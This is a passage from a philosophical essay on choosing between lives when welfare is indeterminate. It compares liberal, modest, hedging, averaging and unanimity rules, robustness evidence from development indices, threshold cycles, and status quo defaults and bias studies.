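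Bales gives a counterexample to both Rinard's view and the liberal rule. There are three options and two precisifications. On the first precisification, A is better than B, which is better than C. On the second, B and C are equally good and A is worse. No option is best on both, and C is tied for best on the second, so the liberal rule permits C. On Rinard's view, there is no fact about whether to choose C. But C is clearly a bad choice, because B is at least as good on both precisifications and better on the first.

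Something similar can happen with the four lives. Suppose we add a clumsier cure for chronic pain, worth (51, 51, 52) for pleasure, desire and objective goods. It ties with M for objective goods and is worse in the other two columns. The liberal rule permits it anyway, because no available life has more objective goods. The counterexample also shows that we can criticise an indeterminately permissible choice neutrally after all, since we can object to the clumsier cure without favouring any column. But a defender of the liberal rule can easily answer this case. If every admissible precisification gives each good some weight, M is strictly better than the clumsier cure on all of them, so the liberal rule does not permit it.

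Bales offers two replacements, depending on whether compromise is acceptable. His *modest* rule keeps the ban on compromise. It permits an option that is best on some precisification, provided that no other option is at least as good on every precisification and better on at least one. This excludes C and the clumsier cure but still permits M, P and E.

The alternative allows hedging. Suppose pleasure and objective goods were the only admissible precisifications. Among M, P and E, M would be best on one and worst on the other, E would be the reverse, and P would be second on both. The liberal and modest rules forbid P because it is never best, but someone who wants to avoid the worst outcome on either view might reasonably choose it.

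The simplest rule that allows this is *ordinal hedging*, which permits every option that survives the dominance test in the modest rule, even if it is never best. *Maximality* is a nearly identical rule for sets of probabilities. *What are your cruxes for imprecise probabilities / decision rules?*, a question posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes it as permitting anything you do not disprefer to something else. The one difference is that maximality excludes an option only if another is strictly better on every probability distribution in the set.

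Ordinal hedging ignores how much is at stake, as Bales shows with another trip through the Cabinet. Bertha can have $100 now, or $1,000 for the person who comes out, or $50.01 for each of them. If she survives, the split gives her $100.02, which is two cents better than taking $100 now. If she doesn't, it gives her $49.99 less. Ordinal hedging permits the split because neither alternative dominates it. The split is better than $100 now if Bertha survives, and better than leaving everything to the person who comes out if she doesn't. But compared with taking $100 now, two cents is a poor return for risking nearly half the money. ("Risking" is not quite the right word, since nothing here is a matter of chance.)

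Bales's other hedging rule avoids this by adding up the value of each option across the precisifications. Under this rule, Bertha should leave the money to the person who comes out, because that totals $1,000, compared with $200 for taking $100 now and $150.03 for the split. With equal weights, choosing the highest total is the same as choosing the highest average.

The table compares these rules when x is 100, using only the three pure columns. The last column adds N, the insomnia treatment, which is worth (60, 52, 51).

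| Rule | S, M, P and E available | N also available |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimity, undominated version | M | M or N |
| Liberal | M, P or E | M, P or E |
| Modest | M, P or E | M, P or E |
| Ordinal hedging | M, P or E | M, N, P or E |
| Equal-weight averaging | M | N |

The liberal and modest rules permit permanent bliss (E) but forbid treating insomnia (N), although N is a determinate improvement on the patient's present life (S). They forbid N because it is not the best life in any column. Admitting mixtures would solve the problem, since N comes first when each good has a third of the weight. But a rule that can forbid N while permitting E would be a strange one for a doctor to follow. The problem arises because the rules compare every life with the best available one instead of with S.

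### Averaging across precisifications

Averaging seems like the natural compromise between vetoing every contested life and permitting most of them. It reflects how much better or worse a life is on each precisification, and it never selects a dominated option. It also avoids the oddity of minimax regret, because a life's average doesn't depend on which other lives are available.

Averaging is not especially permissive either. With equal weights, M's average is about 53.7 and P's is about 52.7, so averaging never chooses P. It chooses E, permanent bliss, only when x is above 111. Minimax regret chooses E once x passes 104, so averaging is the more cautious rule when x is between 104 and 111.

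These results depend heavily on the weights. E wins once x passes 85 if pleasure has half the weight and the other goods have a quarter each, but not until x passes 307 if pleasure has a tenth and the others share the rest equally. Bales allows for unequal weights. In the Cabinet, for example, it might make sense to give more weight to survival if the person who comes out is very similar to the one who went in. A comparable basis for weighting pleasure and friendship is hard to find. If we knew how much weight to give the precisification on which only pleasure matters, we would be close to having the exchange rate whose absence caused the problem.

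Like minimax regret, averaging requires a common unit. It also treats indeterminacy as if it were chance. In the Cabinet, with equal weights, Alpha should invest whenever being rich afterwards is worth more than 20, just as she should if she had even odds of survival. Williams would reject this because he thinks indeterminacy gives no reason to hedge. People who don't share that view may find averaging more sensible than his arbitrary choice, particularly when someone else must live with the result. But they can't defend it by saying it does best on average in the long run, because repeating the choice a thousand times would not make E turn out better than S in some cases and worse in others.

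### Other grounds for caution

Irreversibility is normally a reason for caution because waiting could bring information. That reason is weaker here, since waiting will not reveal whether P is better than S. Waiting also causes irreversible losses. On the pleasure precisification, a year at S is much worse than a year at E.

But people can change their minds even when there is nothing to discover. Someone who chooses a temporary version of P can find out how she feels about her lost capacities and return to S if she misses them. If she chooses permanent bliss, she may lose the abilities she needs to reconsider. If there is no fact about which life is better, the chance to think again seems worth keeping, because only her own judgment could settle the matter. This is a good reason to try a reversible version of a treatment before a permanent one, but not a reason to refuse both.

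The affected person's own view gives better support for protection. Andersson and Herlitz suggest that when one set of criteria cannot rank the options, others can be used, such as what fits best with the person's earlier choices. Sartre's student, for instance, could decide for himself what kind of life to lead. If someone has to judge arbitrarily whether P is better than S, the obvious person to do it is the one who will live with the result. A doctor who imposes P on an unwilling patient replaces the patient's judgment with her own, which is no better grounded.

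This is also a more convincing reason to object to imposing contested lives than the claim that every precisification must agree, but it supports requiring consent rather than the unanimity rule. The unanimity rule forbids P even if a patient understands it and asks for it, and it allows her doctor to give her M even if she refuses. A consent rule would let her have P and would not allow her doctor to give her M. Her wishes help determine her score in the desire column, but they also give her authority over the decision whatever the scores are.

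Consent doesn't help with people who have no settled view, such as infants. It is also awkward when a treatment changes what people want. Someone at S may be horrified by permanent bliss, although she would presumably be delighted with it afterwards. Asking her before the treatment avoids manufacturing consent, but it gives her present values priority over her later ones, and a defender of E could ask why. For an infant, the unanimity rule may be a reasonable substitute for consent. Parents who have to explain a permanent change to their grown-up child could at least say that it was an improvement on every acceptable view of her welfare.

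Finally, indeterminacy is rarely the only problem. A doctor may also not know how much memory P destroys, or whether the pleasure in E will last. These are ordinary factual questions, and caution about them can have its usual justification. Williams acknowledges that we still need a theory that covers ignorance and indeterminacy together. His earlier paper sketches one approach, dealing with ignorance separately within each precisification and then applying his account of indeterminacy to the results.

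Suppose the procedure sometimes fails, so that E is equally likely to have a pleasure score of 100 or 40. If we use expected values within each column, E scores 70 for pleasure, which is still higher than P's 62, so the liberal rule permits it. If we are cautious about the facts and use the worst case within each column, E scores only 40 for pleasure and is no longer the best life in any column, so the liberal rule forbids it. This ban would last only while the outcome of the procedure was uncertain. If trials led to a procedure that never failed, E would score 100 again and the liberal rule would permit it.

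## How often no change qualifies

The liberal rule can allow a doctor to move a patient into permanent bliss (E). The unanimity rule forbids this, but critics suspect that it would also forbid nearly everything else (the paralysis objection).

A rule can be even less helpful if it also forbids doing nothing. Suppose someone must choose between the arts charity and the homeless charity, believes that borderline claims are not true, and does something only if it is true that she may do it. Because it is indeterminate which gift is better, it is not true of either gift that it is permissible, so her rule forbids both. Williams objects that people should be able to follow advice, and when there are only two options, they can follow "do either" but not "do neither". He therefore thinks that someone with this theory of truth should rule out an act only if it is true that the act is impermissible,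 which allows either gift.

The unanimity rule usually permits at least one option, because staying at S, the status quo, needs no approval. The exception is when there is no status quo to keep. If an operation will leave a patient with either P (engineered mood) or E, and the surgeon has to choose, the outright-winner version of the rule forbids both. In ordinary cases, the objection is that people following the rule would turn down too many changes worth making. How serious that is depends on how often precisifications of welfare agree.

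### The odds of agreement

Suppose a change is equally likely to help or harm on each of $k$ precisifications, and that these are independent of each other. The probability that it helps on all of them is

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^k = 2^{-k}.$$

If each precisification is equally likely to rank a change as better or worse, independently of the others, 12.5 per cent of changes would be determinately better with three precisifications, 3.1 per cent with five and 0.1 per cent with ten. The same proportion would be determinately worse, so with ten precisifications about 99.8 per cent of changes would be contested.

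The calculation is pessimistic, partly because doctors don't propose changes at random. If a treatment has a 90 per cent chance of being an improvement on each precisification, it passes 73 per cent of the time with three precisifications and 35 per cent of the time with ten. People can also look at more than one option. With three precisifications, six random options give a better than even chance that at least one will pass, while with ten it takes 710.

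Precisifications of well-being are not independent, because the goods they measure usually go together. Suppose there are $k$ precisifications, and the gain on each is the sum of a shared part and a separate part, all drawn independently from the same distribution, which is symmetric around zero. Every gain is positive exactly when the shared part is larger than the negative of each separate part. By symmetry, these $k+1$ numbers all have the same distribution, so the shared part is the largest with probability $1/(k+1)$.

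| Precisifications | Chance of passing if independent | Chance of passing with a shared part |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12.5% | 25% |
| 5 | 3.1% | 16.7% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 9.1% |

So the number of precisifications is a poor guide to how much the unanimity rule would forbid. The rule might forbid hardly more changes with thousands of slightly different weightings of the same goods than with two of them.

### Small disagreements and trade

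When a change has to satisfy more than one person, even small inconsistencies in each person's preferences can mean that no change qualifies. Mandler (2014), in *Indecisiveness in behavioral welfare economics*, studies a close relative of Bernheim and Rangel's unambiguous-choice criterion, under which one option beats another if a person sometimes chooses it over the other and never does the reverse. An allocation of goods is *Pareto optimal* if no other allocation would make someone better off without making anyone worse off. Mandler shows that if people's preferences differ even slightly from one choice situation to another, every allocation can be Pareto optimal, in which case the criterion would never recommend a reallocation.

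Suppose a baker thinks an apple is worth 1.04 loaves of bread, and a fruit grower thinks it is worth 0.98. If they trade an apple for one loaf, both gain. Now suppose each values an apple 0.05 loaves more in the morning and 0.05 less in the evening, which gives each of them two rankings. The baker values an apple at 1.09 or 0.99 loaves, so she gains on both rankings only if the price is below 0.99. The grower values it at 1.03 or 0.93, so he gains on both only if the price is above 1.03. No price satisfies both of them, so the criterion no longer recommends a trade.

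People usually value another apple less when they already have many, so their valuations move closer together as they trade. If their preferences were settled, they could keep making mutually beneficial trades until their valuations were equal. But if each person has a range of valuations, no trade counts as an improvement once the ranges overlap. Many more allocations therefore leave no room for improvement under the criterion. With two people and two goods, these allocations form a thick band instead of a thin line. Mandler shows more generally that the set of Pareto optima has the same dimension as the set of all allocations.

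He concludes that a small distortion would call for no policy response. Suppose a tax on apples means that the last apple sold is worth 3 per cent more to the buyer than to the seller. If each person's valuation varies by 5 per cent in either direction, the two ranges overlap, and abolishing the tax is not an unambiguous improvement. But if the gap were 20 per cent, even the buyer's lowest valuation would be well above the seller's highest, so abolishing the tax would be an unambiguous improvement.

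The same small disagreement does much less harm when only one person is involved. Suppose she gains or loses random amounts of apples and bread, and an apple is worth 0.95 loaves on one ranking and 1.05 on the other. The two rankings differ on only 1.6 per cent of such changes. The others mostly involve gaining both goods, losing both, or exchanging them at a rate that is clearly good or bad. She would have trouble only once she had made all the easy improvements and every remaining option meant trading one good for about the same value of the other. Even then, she would lose little by choosing the wrong ranking. The same isn't true of P and E, where the precisifications differ greatly.

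Bernheim (2016), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, recommends accepting the ambiguity. If the lowest price someone would accept for an object varies from $3 to $5 depending on the situation, then owning it is worth at least $3 and no more than $5 to her. She should buy it for $2 and not for $6, but we don't know whether she should buy it for $4. This is a reasonable position for an economist evaluating a policy. But a doctor has to either treat a patient or leave her alone, even when it's unclear which is better, and under the unanimity rule the doctor then leaves her alone.

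### Rankings of countries

The United Nations' Human Development Index provides some evidence of how often a change of weights would reverse a comparison of welfare. The index scores countries on health, education and income, and traditionally averaged the three scores with equal weights. Foster, McGillivray and Seth (2009), in *Rank Robustness of Composite Indices*, examined how many of its rankings depend on that choice. They call a comparison fully robust if no set of weights would reverse it, which is true exactly when the higher-ranked country scores at least as well on every component. In the 2004 data for 177 countries, 10,875 of the 15,576 pairs (69.8 per cent) were fully robust.

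The overall scores don't show which comparisons these are. Australia led Sweden by 0.006, and Ireland led Canada by the same amount. Australia did better than Sweden on all three components, so no weights could put Sweden ahead. But Ireland was behind Canada on health, and moving five percentage points of weight to health from each of the other components is enough to reverse their order.

Foster and colleagues also tested an index of economic freedom and three versions of an environmental index. The last column of the table gives the share of robust comparisons we would expect if the components were independent. This share is twice $2^{-k}$, because either country in a pair could be the better one.

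| Index | Components | Fully robust pairs | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human development, 2004 | 3 | 69.8% | 25% |
| Environmental performance | 2 | 47.4% | 50% |
| Environmental performance | 6 | 4.2% | 3.1% |
| Environmental performance | 10 | 1.5% | 0.2% |
| Economic freedom | 10 | 6.5% | 0.2% |

The development index is fairly robust because healthy countries also tend to be rich and educated. Foster and colleagues prove that adding copies of a component doesn't affect robustness as long as the copies split its original weight, so the number of components doesn't matter in itself. The more detailed environmental indices are less robust because the separate parts of a component sometimes rank countries differently.

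The figure of 69.8 per cent is encouraging, but many of these comparisons are between a country that is doing very well and one that is doing very badly. Among the ten highest-ranked countries, only 4 of the 45 comparisons were fully robust. These countries have already made most of the easy improvements, so the differences between them often involve trade-offs. The same might be true of lives that are already good.

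The unanimity rule applies to changes from a starting point, and the evidence there is worse than for comparisons between countries, which are also not choices that anyone faces. Seth and McGillivray (2016), in *Composite Indices, Alternative Weights, and Comparison Robustness*, examined countries whose development index rose at some time between 1980 and 2013, and found that more than two-thirds of the improvements were not robust to the alternative weights they selected. If governments had followed the unanimity rule with those weights, and had known the results in advance, they would have had to reject most of these improvements. Many people would take that as an argument against the rule.

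These figures provide little evidence about contested lives, because health, education and income have common causes, whereas the designers of E deliberately raised pleasure at the expense of everything else. The development data suggest that the rule would often permit ordinary improvements for people who are badly off, but fewer for people who are well off.

### Vetoes and vague boundaries

P's loss on objective goods is enough by itself to block P. The unanimity rule would still forbid P if P were better on ninety-nine other precisifications, or if the loss were a tenth of a point instead of ten.

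Adding a precisification never makes the rule permit more. Anyone who gets a new standard accepted as admissible can therefore use it to block changes. Suppose some people think an unaltered body is good for its owner, whatever else happens to her. If they could add a column for naturalness in which S scored 50 and M, the cure for chronic pain, scored 49, the rule would forbid the cure.

A defender can reply that the rule is supposed to work this way, because if the standard really is admissible, it is not settled that the cure is an improvement. But the test for admissibility is lenient, and some standards that hardly anyone holds may pass it. As we admit more views of welfare, the rule lets us do less for people.

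The word "admissible" is also vague. P beats S as long as objective goods have less than 37.5 per cent of the weight. Suppose a weight of 35 per cent is clearly admissible, 40 per cent is clearly not, and everything in between is borderline. Then it is indeterminate whether P is determinately better than S, and the rule no longer gives a definite answer. Williams similarly argues that when we try to write indeterminacy out of moral rules, the terms in the new rules may have borderline cases of their own.

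A cautious doctor could count every weighting that is not clearly inadmissible. That would exclude P, but there may be no exact point at which weightings become clearly inadmissible either. If she kept widening the set to be safe, she would permit fewer changes each time. She would still permit M, because it beats S even on the three pure columns, but she would eventually rule out every change that involves any sacrifice.

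### Narrowing the set

The obvious remedy is to exclude extreme standards, and there may be little alternative. In a later version of their paper, Foster, McGillivray and Seth (2012) prove that a ranking must be a unanimity ranking over some set of weights if it is transitive and continuous, respects improvements in every component, and keeps two options in the same order when both are mixed with the same third option. Anyone who wants more changes to qualify must therefore use a smaller set of weights or give up one of these attractive properties.

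For the development index, Foster and colleagues try a smaller set of weightings. Each combines equal weights, which count for three-quarters, with any weighting for the remaining quarter, so each component gets between 25 and 50 per cent of the weight. The share of robust comparisons rises from 69.8 to 91.8 per cent. Among the top ten countries, the number of robust comparisons rises from 4 to 21 of the 45 pairs.

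This method treats the equal weights as the ones we have most confidence in. That makes sense if there are correct weights that we are trying to estimate, but not if there is no fact about how much pleasure friendship is worth. Seth and McGillivray (2018) point out that it is hard to say how much confidence anyone has in the original weights. They assume instead that people have agreed on a minimum and a maximum weight for each component. They also argue that giving one component all the weight defeats the purpose of having several.

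The table shows what happens to P and E if every good must have a minimum weight. As before, x is E's pleasure score.

| Minimum weight for each good | Is P permitted from S? | Is E permitted from S? |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | Never |
| 10% | No | If x is above 380 |
| 25% | No | If x is above 140 |
| 30% | Yes | If x is above about 113 |

Narrowing the set can make the rule permit the most extreme life before the milder one. With a minimum weight of 25 per cent on pleasure, the rule still forbids P, which falls half a point short on the least favourable weighting. But it permits E, the life of permanent bliss, as soon as x passes 140, even though E has only ten points of objective goods. If pleasure always has some weight, enough pleasure can make up for any loss. The unanimity rule forbade E at every value of x only because a change had to be an improvement even on standards that give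 pleasure no weight.

Supporters of caution could restore the protection by admitting a standard that is not a weighted average. On such a standard, a life with fewer than 20 points of objective goods might be worse than S no matter how pleasant it was, while P's 40 points could be enough. This view of welfare is plausible, and it would keep people out of E without necessarily keeping them out of P. But it gives one standard a veto over bliss, so its supporters can't also object to vetoes in general.

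### Two-thirds of the precisifications

Another remedy is to permit a change if it improves welfare under at least two-thirds of the admissible precisifications. With the three pure columns, this permits M and P but not E.

Unfortunately, a threshold can produce cycles. Consider three lives with these scores for pleasure, desire and objective goods:

| Life | Pleasure | Desire | Objective goods |
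|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 50 | 40 |
| B | 50 | 40 | 60 |
| C | 40 | 60 | 50 |

Life A is better than life B on pleasure and desire, B is better than life C on pleasure and objective goods, and C is better than A on desire and objective goods. Whichever of these lives a person has, changing it for one of the others would be an improvement on two-thirds of the precisifications.

The cycle can also be harmful. Someone at A could accept a slightly worse version of C, worth (39, 59, 49), then a worse version of B, worth (48, 38, 58), and then a worse version of A, worth (57, 47, 37). Two of the three precisifications favour each step, but she ends up three points worse off on all of them. This could not happen under the unanimity rule, because it allows only changes that leave her better off on every precisification.

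A higher threshold prevents short cycles but not long ones. Suppose a change must be favoured by more than two-thirds of the precisifications. If three changes each meet this threshold, fewer than a third of the precisifications do not favour any given one, so at least one precisification favours all three. The three changes therefore cannot form a cycle, because no single precisification can rank A above B, B above C and C above A. To prevent a cycle of four lives the threshold must be above three-quarters, and for a cycle of a hundred it must be above 99 per cent. A threshold that excluded cycles of every length would therefore be almost the same as requiring unanimity.

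It is also unclear what to count because, unlike voters, precisifications can be divided up in different ways. If knowledge and friendship had separate columns and P did worse on both, only two of four precisifications would favour P, so P would fail. If we counted every possible weighting of the original three goods equally, P would beat S on about 72 per cent of them, and E would beat S on about 46 per cent when x is 100. Once x passed 157, more than two-thirds of the weightings would favour E.

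Finally, a threshold ignores how much is at stake. It would permit a life worth (51, 51, 10), which gains a point on two precisifications and loses forty on the third. Williams recognizes a related problem on the theory that truth comes in degrees. He suggests choosing the option for which "this is permissible" is truest, but concedes in a note that the same advice fails for ordinary uncertainty. Suppose a doctor has three drugs for a patient's rash. One will certainly relieve it. Of the other two, one would cure it completely and one would kill him, but she doesn't know which. She should obviously give him the safe drug, even though it has no chance of being the best choice and each of the others has an even chance.

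### Degrees of admissibility

Perhaps it is a mistake to treat precisifications as either admissible or inadmissible, with no degrees in between. If giving objective goods 36 per cent of the weight is more clearly admissible than giving them 44 per cent, the two weightings arguably shouldn't count equally against a change. It also seems wrong for P to be acceptable when the maximum admissible weight on objective goods is 37 per cent but forbidden when it is 38.

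A critic may ask why a less admissible weighting should count at all when more admissible ones are available. If two weightings are both admissible because nothing favours either over the other, admissibility may not come in degrees. But the boundary between admissible and inadmissible weightings is vague, and a gradual decline in admissibility describes that at least as well as a sharp cutoff does.

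Foster and colleagues offer a measure that could serve this purpose. Let $A$ be the advantage of one option over another at the original weights, and let $B$ be its greatest disadvantage at any weights. If $B$ is above zero, the robustness of the comparison is

$$r = \frac{A}{A+B}.$$

If the option is never at a disadvantage, $r$ is 1. In general, $r$ is the share of the total weight that we could give to an arbitrary weighting without reversing the comparison. Starting from equal weights, P's advantage over S is about 2.7 and its greatest disadvantage is 10, so its robustness is 21 per cent. M's robustness is 100 per cent, and E's is zero when x is 100.

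Unlike the simple threshold, this measure accounts for the size of gains and losses. However, it requires common units, and extreme pleasure overrides it, as it does the other remedies. E becomes more robust than P once x passes 132, and reaches 45 per cent when x is 200.

A graded verdict still requires a threshold, since the doctor must either treat the patient or not. The verdict would be more useful if her response could also vary by degrees. She might accept a robustness of 20 per cent for a treatment that she could stop after a week and insist on 100 per cent for a permanent one. The exact figures would be arbitrary, but a small mistake about them would matter less than it does under a rule that sets the same threshold for both treatments.

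### Unanimity within groups

Nakamura and Yanagita (2025), in *Partially rational preferences under ambiguity*, study a family of rules that lie between unanimity and permissiveness. Their decision-maker has several "selves", each with its own set of probability distributions. Each self compares gambles by Bewley's unanimity ranking over its set, and the decision-maker considers gamble $f$ at least as good as gamble $g$ if at least one self does. They call this a *generalized Bewley preference*.

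With only one self, the rule is the same as Bewley's ranking. If each self has a single distribution, one favourable distribution is enough, and economists call the preference *justifiable*. To apply the rule to lives, we can replace the selves with groups of precisifications, and the verdicts then depend on how we group them.

| Groups | P and S | E and S, when x is 100 |
|---|---|---|
| All three columns together | Unranked | Unranked |
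| Pleasure with desire; desire with objective goods | P is better | S is better |
| Pleasure alone; desire with objective goods | P is better | Equally good |
| Each column alone | Equally good | Equally good |

("Equally good" only means that each life is at least as good as the other according to some group. Giving one of them an extra point would not break the tie.)

The grouping in the second row gives the results a moderately cautious person might want. It permits the mild alteration of mood and forbids permanent bliss. Raising x wouldn't make E qualify, because E does worse than S on desire and desire belongs to both groups. Under this grouping, no change that does worse on desire can qualify. Someone could defend that by saying that nobody should have a life that satisfies fewer of her desires, but this defense takes a side in the dispute about welfare that the cautious rules were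 supposed to avoid.

We could treat the goods equally by using all three pairs as groups. At least one pair agrees exactly when at least two of the three columns do, so this rule is equivalent to the two-thirds threshold and has the same cycles.

Nakamura and Yanagita allow for such cycles. They don't generally require preferences to be complete or transitive, but they ask what follows from requiring completeness or a weaker form of transitivity. The weaker form applies only when the first and last options are constant, as S is with its 50 in every column. If one constant option is at least as good as some gamble, and that gamble is at least as good as another constant option, then the first option must be at least as good as the last. The decision-maker has to reach verdicts more easily to satisfy completeness and less easily to satisfy weak transitivity.

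The three-pair rule meets both requirements. It ranks every pair of lives, and any two pairs of columns have a column in common, which prevents reversals between constant lives. But A, B and C are not constant, so the weaker condition does not prevent a person from going round the cycle and ending up at (57, 47, 37).

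## Whether the status quo deserves its privilege

When no option qualifies under the unanimity rule, a person keeps the status quo. In the examples so far, the status quo has been S, which is both her current life and the life she will have if nobody intervenes. These two often differ, and someone then has to decide which one counts as the status quo.

### Three defaults

A woman has an illness that is slowly getting worse. Her life now scores (50, 50, 50) on pleasure, desire and objective goods, but without treatment it will fall to (35, 35, 35). A drug would slow the illness and leave her at (45, 46, 44). An operation would stop it, but she would lose some memory and end up at (58, 52, 40). Her surgeon has already booked the operation.

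The status quo could be the patient's *present state*, or what will happen if the surgeon does nothing from now on (*inaction*). It could also be the *expected course*, which here is the operation, even though that requires the surgeon to act.

| Default | Its value | Drug | Operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present state | (50, 50, 50) | Worse in every column | Contested |
| Inaction | (35, 35, 35) | Better in every column | Better in every column |
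| Expected course | (58, 52, 40) | Contested | Already the default |

If inaction is the default, the surgeon may choose either treatment. If the expected course is the default, he has to operate. If the patient's present state is the default, neither treatment qualifies, and he can't preserve that state because it is about to end. If he withholds treatment to try to preserve it, she will end up with 35 in every column, which is determinately worse than the result of either treatment.

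The result of inaction, which looks like the right default for this patient, depends on who is deciding. Her family doctor could cancel the operation and prescribe the drug. If he does nothing, the operation goes ahead, so the drug is a contested alternative when he is deciding, but a determinate improvement when the surgeon is.

It is also unclear which features of a situation must stay the same for it to count as unchanged. Nebel (2015) points out in *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value* that a Coca-Cola drinker may be attached to the brand more than to the taste, and what counts as no change can depend on which of the two we consider. The operation preserves the patient's health but harms her memory, and the drug does the reverse, so someone could describe either as keeping things as they are.

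### The symmetry objection

Now suppose that nobody is ill and the four lives are stable, so that all three defaults coincide. From S, the unanimity rule allows only a move to M (the cure for chronic pain). But a person who starts at P (engineered mood with some lost capacities) has to stay there, because no other life is determinately better. M and S would both give her more objective goods but less pleasure and fewer satisfied desires, while E (engineered bliss) would give her more pleasure but no other benefit. Someone who starts at E also has to stay, because every other life has far less pleasure.

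The rule therefore also keeps people in a contested life once they are there. A clinic would break the rule by moving a woman from S to E without asking her, but a doctor would also break it by moving her back. The smallest-gain rule has the same result, since even M's smallest gain over E is −45. Maximin and minimax regret don't have this result, because they ignore where a person starts.

The term "contested life" partly obscures the problem, because a life is contested only relative to a status quo. For the woman at E, S is the contested life. A defender could accept this and say that the rule protects people from contested *changes*. This is consistent, but much of the appeal of caution came from the thought that permanent bliss might be a terrible life by some acceptable standard, and by that standard it is just as terrible for someone already living it.

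Another response is to fix the default at the life a person had before anyone interfered. The doctor could then move the woman from E to M, which is determinately better than her life before the clinic interfered. This seems right the day after the procedure but is harder to accept thirty years later, and it does not settle the case of someone who was at P from birth.

### The reversal tests

In *The Reversal Test*, Bostrom and Ord (2006) propose a way to tell when people favour the status quo by mistake. They have in mind people who think safely raising human intelligence would have bad consequences overall.

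1. Someone thinks that changing a parameter in one direction would make things worse overall.
2. We ask her about a change in the opposite direction.
3. If she thinks that would also make things worse, she has to explain why the parameter cannot be usefully changed.
4. If she has no good explanation, we have reason to suspect status quo bias.

The reasoning is that a parameter such as intelligence can take many values, but only a few can be better than the values just above and below them, so it would be a coincidence if the actual value were one of those.

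Some people can meet the challenge. The ratio of heart size to body size is probably close to its best value, since evolution would have selected against a much worse one. Making everyone four inches taller would mean changing clothes, buildings and vehicles for no obvious benefit. The philosopher Michael Sandel opposes genetic enhancement because he thinks parents should be open to whatever child they get. He may meet the challenge in a different way, since he seems to think parents should have less influence over their children than they do now.

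We can apply the test to P by viewing it as the result of a treatment that adds 12 points of pleasure and 6 of desire and removes 10 of objective goods. The opposite treatment would turn S into G, a gloomier life with sharper faculties, worth (38, 44, 60). The unanimity rule forbids both treatments, so at first it seems to fail the test.

But someone who follows the rule doesn't have to believe that P and G are both worse than S, and can't consistently believe it. P is best for pleasure and desire, G is best for objective goods, and S comes second in every column. On any weighted average, P is above S by as much as G is below it, or the reverse, so at least one of them is always at least as good as S. It is therefore determinately true that S is not better than both.

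This avoids the charge of a mistaken belief, but the rule awkwardly keeps a person at S even though no admissible weighting makes S the best of the three lives. A defender can reply that no doctor can offer the patient "whichever of P and G is better", since there is no fact about which is better. Each treatment a doctor can actually give her is a loss on some precisification.

Bostrom and Ord concede in a footnote that their test is less decisive about very large changes, because a wide range of values is more likely than a narrow one to contain an optimum. The test is therefore less useful for judging E, which is far from S on every measure.

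Their *double reversal test* is meant for people who justify their preference for the status quo by citing, for example, the cost of the transition. Imagine that a poison gets into the water supply and will cause mild brain damage. A safe gene therapy would permanently raise everyone's intelligence by just enough to cancel the effect, so people take it. Years later the poison begins to disappear, and everyone will become more intelligent than they were at the start. Hardly anyone would say that they should add more poison to the water to prevent this. But letting the poison disappear has the same result as taking the therapy when there was no poison. Someone who would accept the therapy and later would not add poison therefore has a strong reason to think that the therapy would have been good even without the poison.

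The test uses two of the defaults. People who take the therapy preserve their present state, and people who then leave the water alone accept the result of inaction.

Suppose that a contaminant would turn S into G, and that the treatment behind P would cancel it. Someone who always uses the present state as her default would give the treatment to keep people at S, then intervene again when the contaminant disappeared to stop them drifting to P. Someone who always uses inaction as her default would not give the treatment, because S is contested relative to G. If another doctor had already given it, she would let people drift to P once the contaminant disappeared. Neither would both give the treatment and then allow the drift, as the test requires, so the test provides no argument for P against a person who sticks to one default. It does challenge anyone who would do both.

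The test is strongest when more of something is better on every precisification, as with relief from pain. The unanimity rule already allows such improvements, at least when inaction is the default.

### Evidence of status quo bias

People can be consistent in principle, but experiments suggest that their judgments often depend on which option is labelled the status quo. Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988), in *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, gave 486 students a questionnaire about imaginary decisions. In one version of an investment question, the student has inherited money and chooses between investments. In other versions, much of the money is already in one of those investments, and moving it costs almost nothing. Each student saw only one version of a question, so any difference between the groups' answers had to come from the wording or from chance.

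Across 66 cases, 46 followed the same pattern. An option was most popular when it was the status quo, less popular in the neutral version and least popular when a different option was the status quo. Samuelson and Zeckhauser summarize the size of the effect in two equations. If a share $n$ of people choose an option in the neutral version, then roughly

$$0.17 + 0.83n$$

choose it when it is the status quo, and $0.83n$ choose it when something else is. An option that would attract half the students with no label attracts about 59 per cent as the status quo and about 41 per cent as an alternative.

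Some of the individual differences were much larger. When students chose between two college jobs, 80 per cent picked the East Coast job if they already had it, compared with 21 per cent if they already had the other. In another question, they played the head of a firm that could move between an old building and a better one. On a common scale, they would pay about 10 per cent of the rent to move to the better building, but wanted a rent reduction of about 22 per cent to move from it to the old one.

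Samuelson and Zeckhauser also studied how Harvard University employees chose their health insurance. Only about 3 per cent changed plans in a typical year. The rest may simply have been happy with their plans, so it is more useful to compare long-standing employees with new ones, who had no plan to keep. Among those aged 42 to 51, about 43 per cent of long-standing employees had the traditional plan, against 23 per cent of new ones. Some of the long-standing employees may have had good reasons to keep it, such as a doctor they didn't want to lose.

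In *Revisiting the status quo bias*, Xiao, Piara and colleagues (2021) repeated four of the questions with two samples of just over 300 Americans. They found the effect for budgets, investments and jobs, but little sign of it for the colour of a new car. They suggest this is because changing the colour of an order costs nothing and involves no uncertainty, and people know which colours they like. If that is right, part of the effect in the other questions may be a sensible response to costs participants imagined.

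Bostrom and Ord describe a survey of Californian electricity customers that comes closest to illustrating the symmetry objection. Some customers had a reliable but more expensive service, and others had a cheaper one with more power cuts. Both groups were asked to choose from six combinations of price and reliability. In the first group, 60.2 per cent preferred the service they had and 5.7 per cent preferred the other group's. In the second, 58.3 per cent preferred the service they had and 5.8 per cent preferred the other group's. Each group chose much as the unanimity rule would have people at S and P choose.

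This weakens one kind of argument for a rule that favours the status quo, which is that most people feel it would be wrong to move someone from S to P. It doesn't refute the rule itself. Samuelson and Zeckhauser found that the effect was smaller when people had a strong preference between the options. Strong preferences are presumably rarer in contested comparisons, so the label should matter more there. A better check on the intuition would be to describe P as the life the person already has and ask whether it would be wrong to move her to S.

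### Who has to agree to staying

The political scientist Douglas Rae made a related objection to unanimous voting in *The Limits of Consensual Decision* (1975). He pointed out that requiring everyone's agreement guarantees only that nobody has to live under a new arrangement she has not accepted. If ninety-nine people want a change and one blocks it, the ninety-nine have to live under the old arrangement without having agreed to it. The old arrangement may also get worse by itself, and one person can then block any repair.

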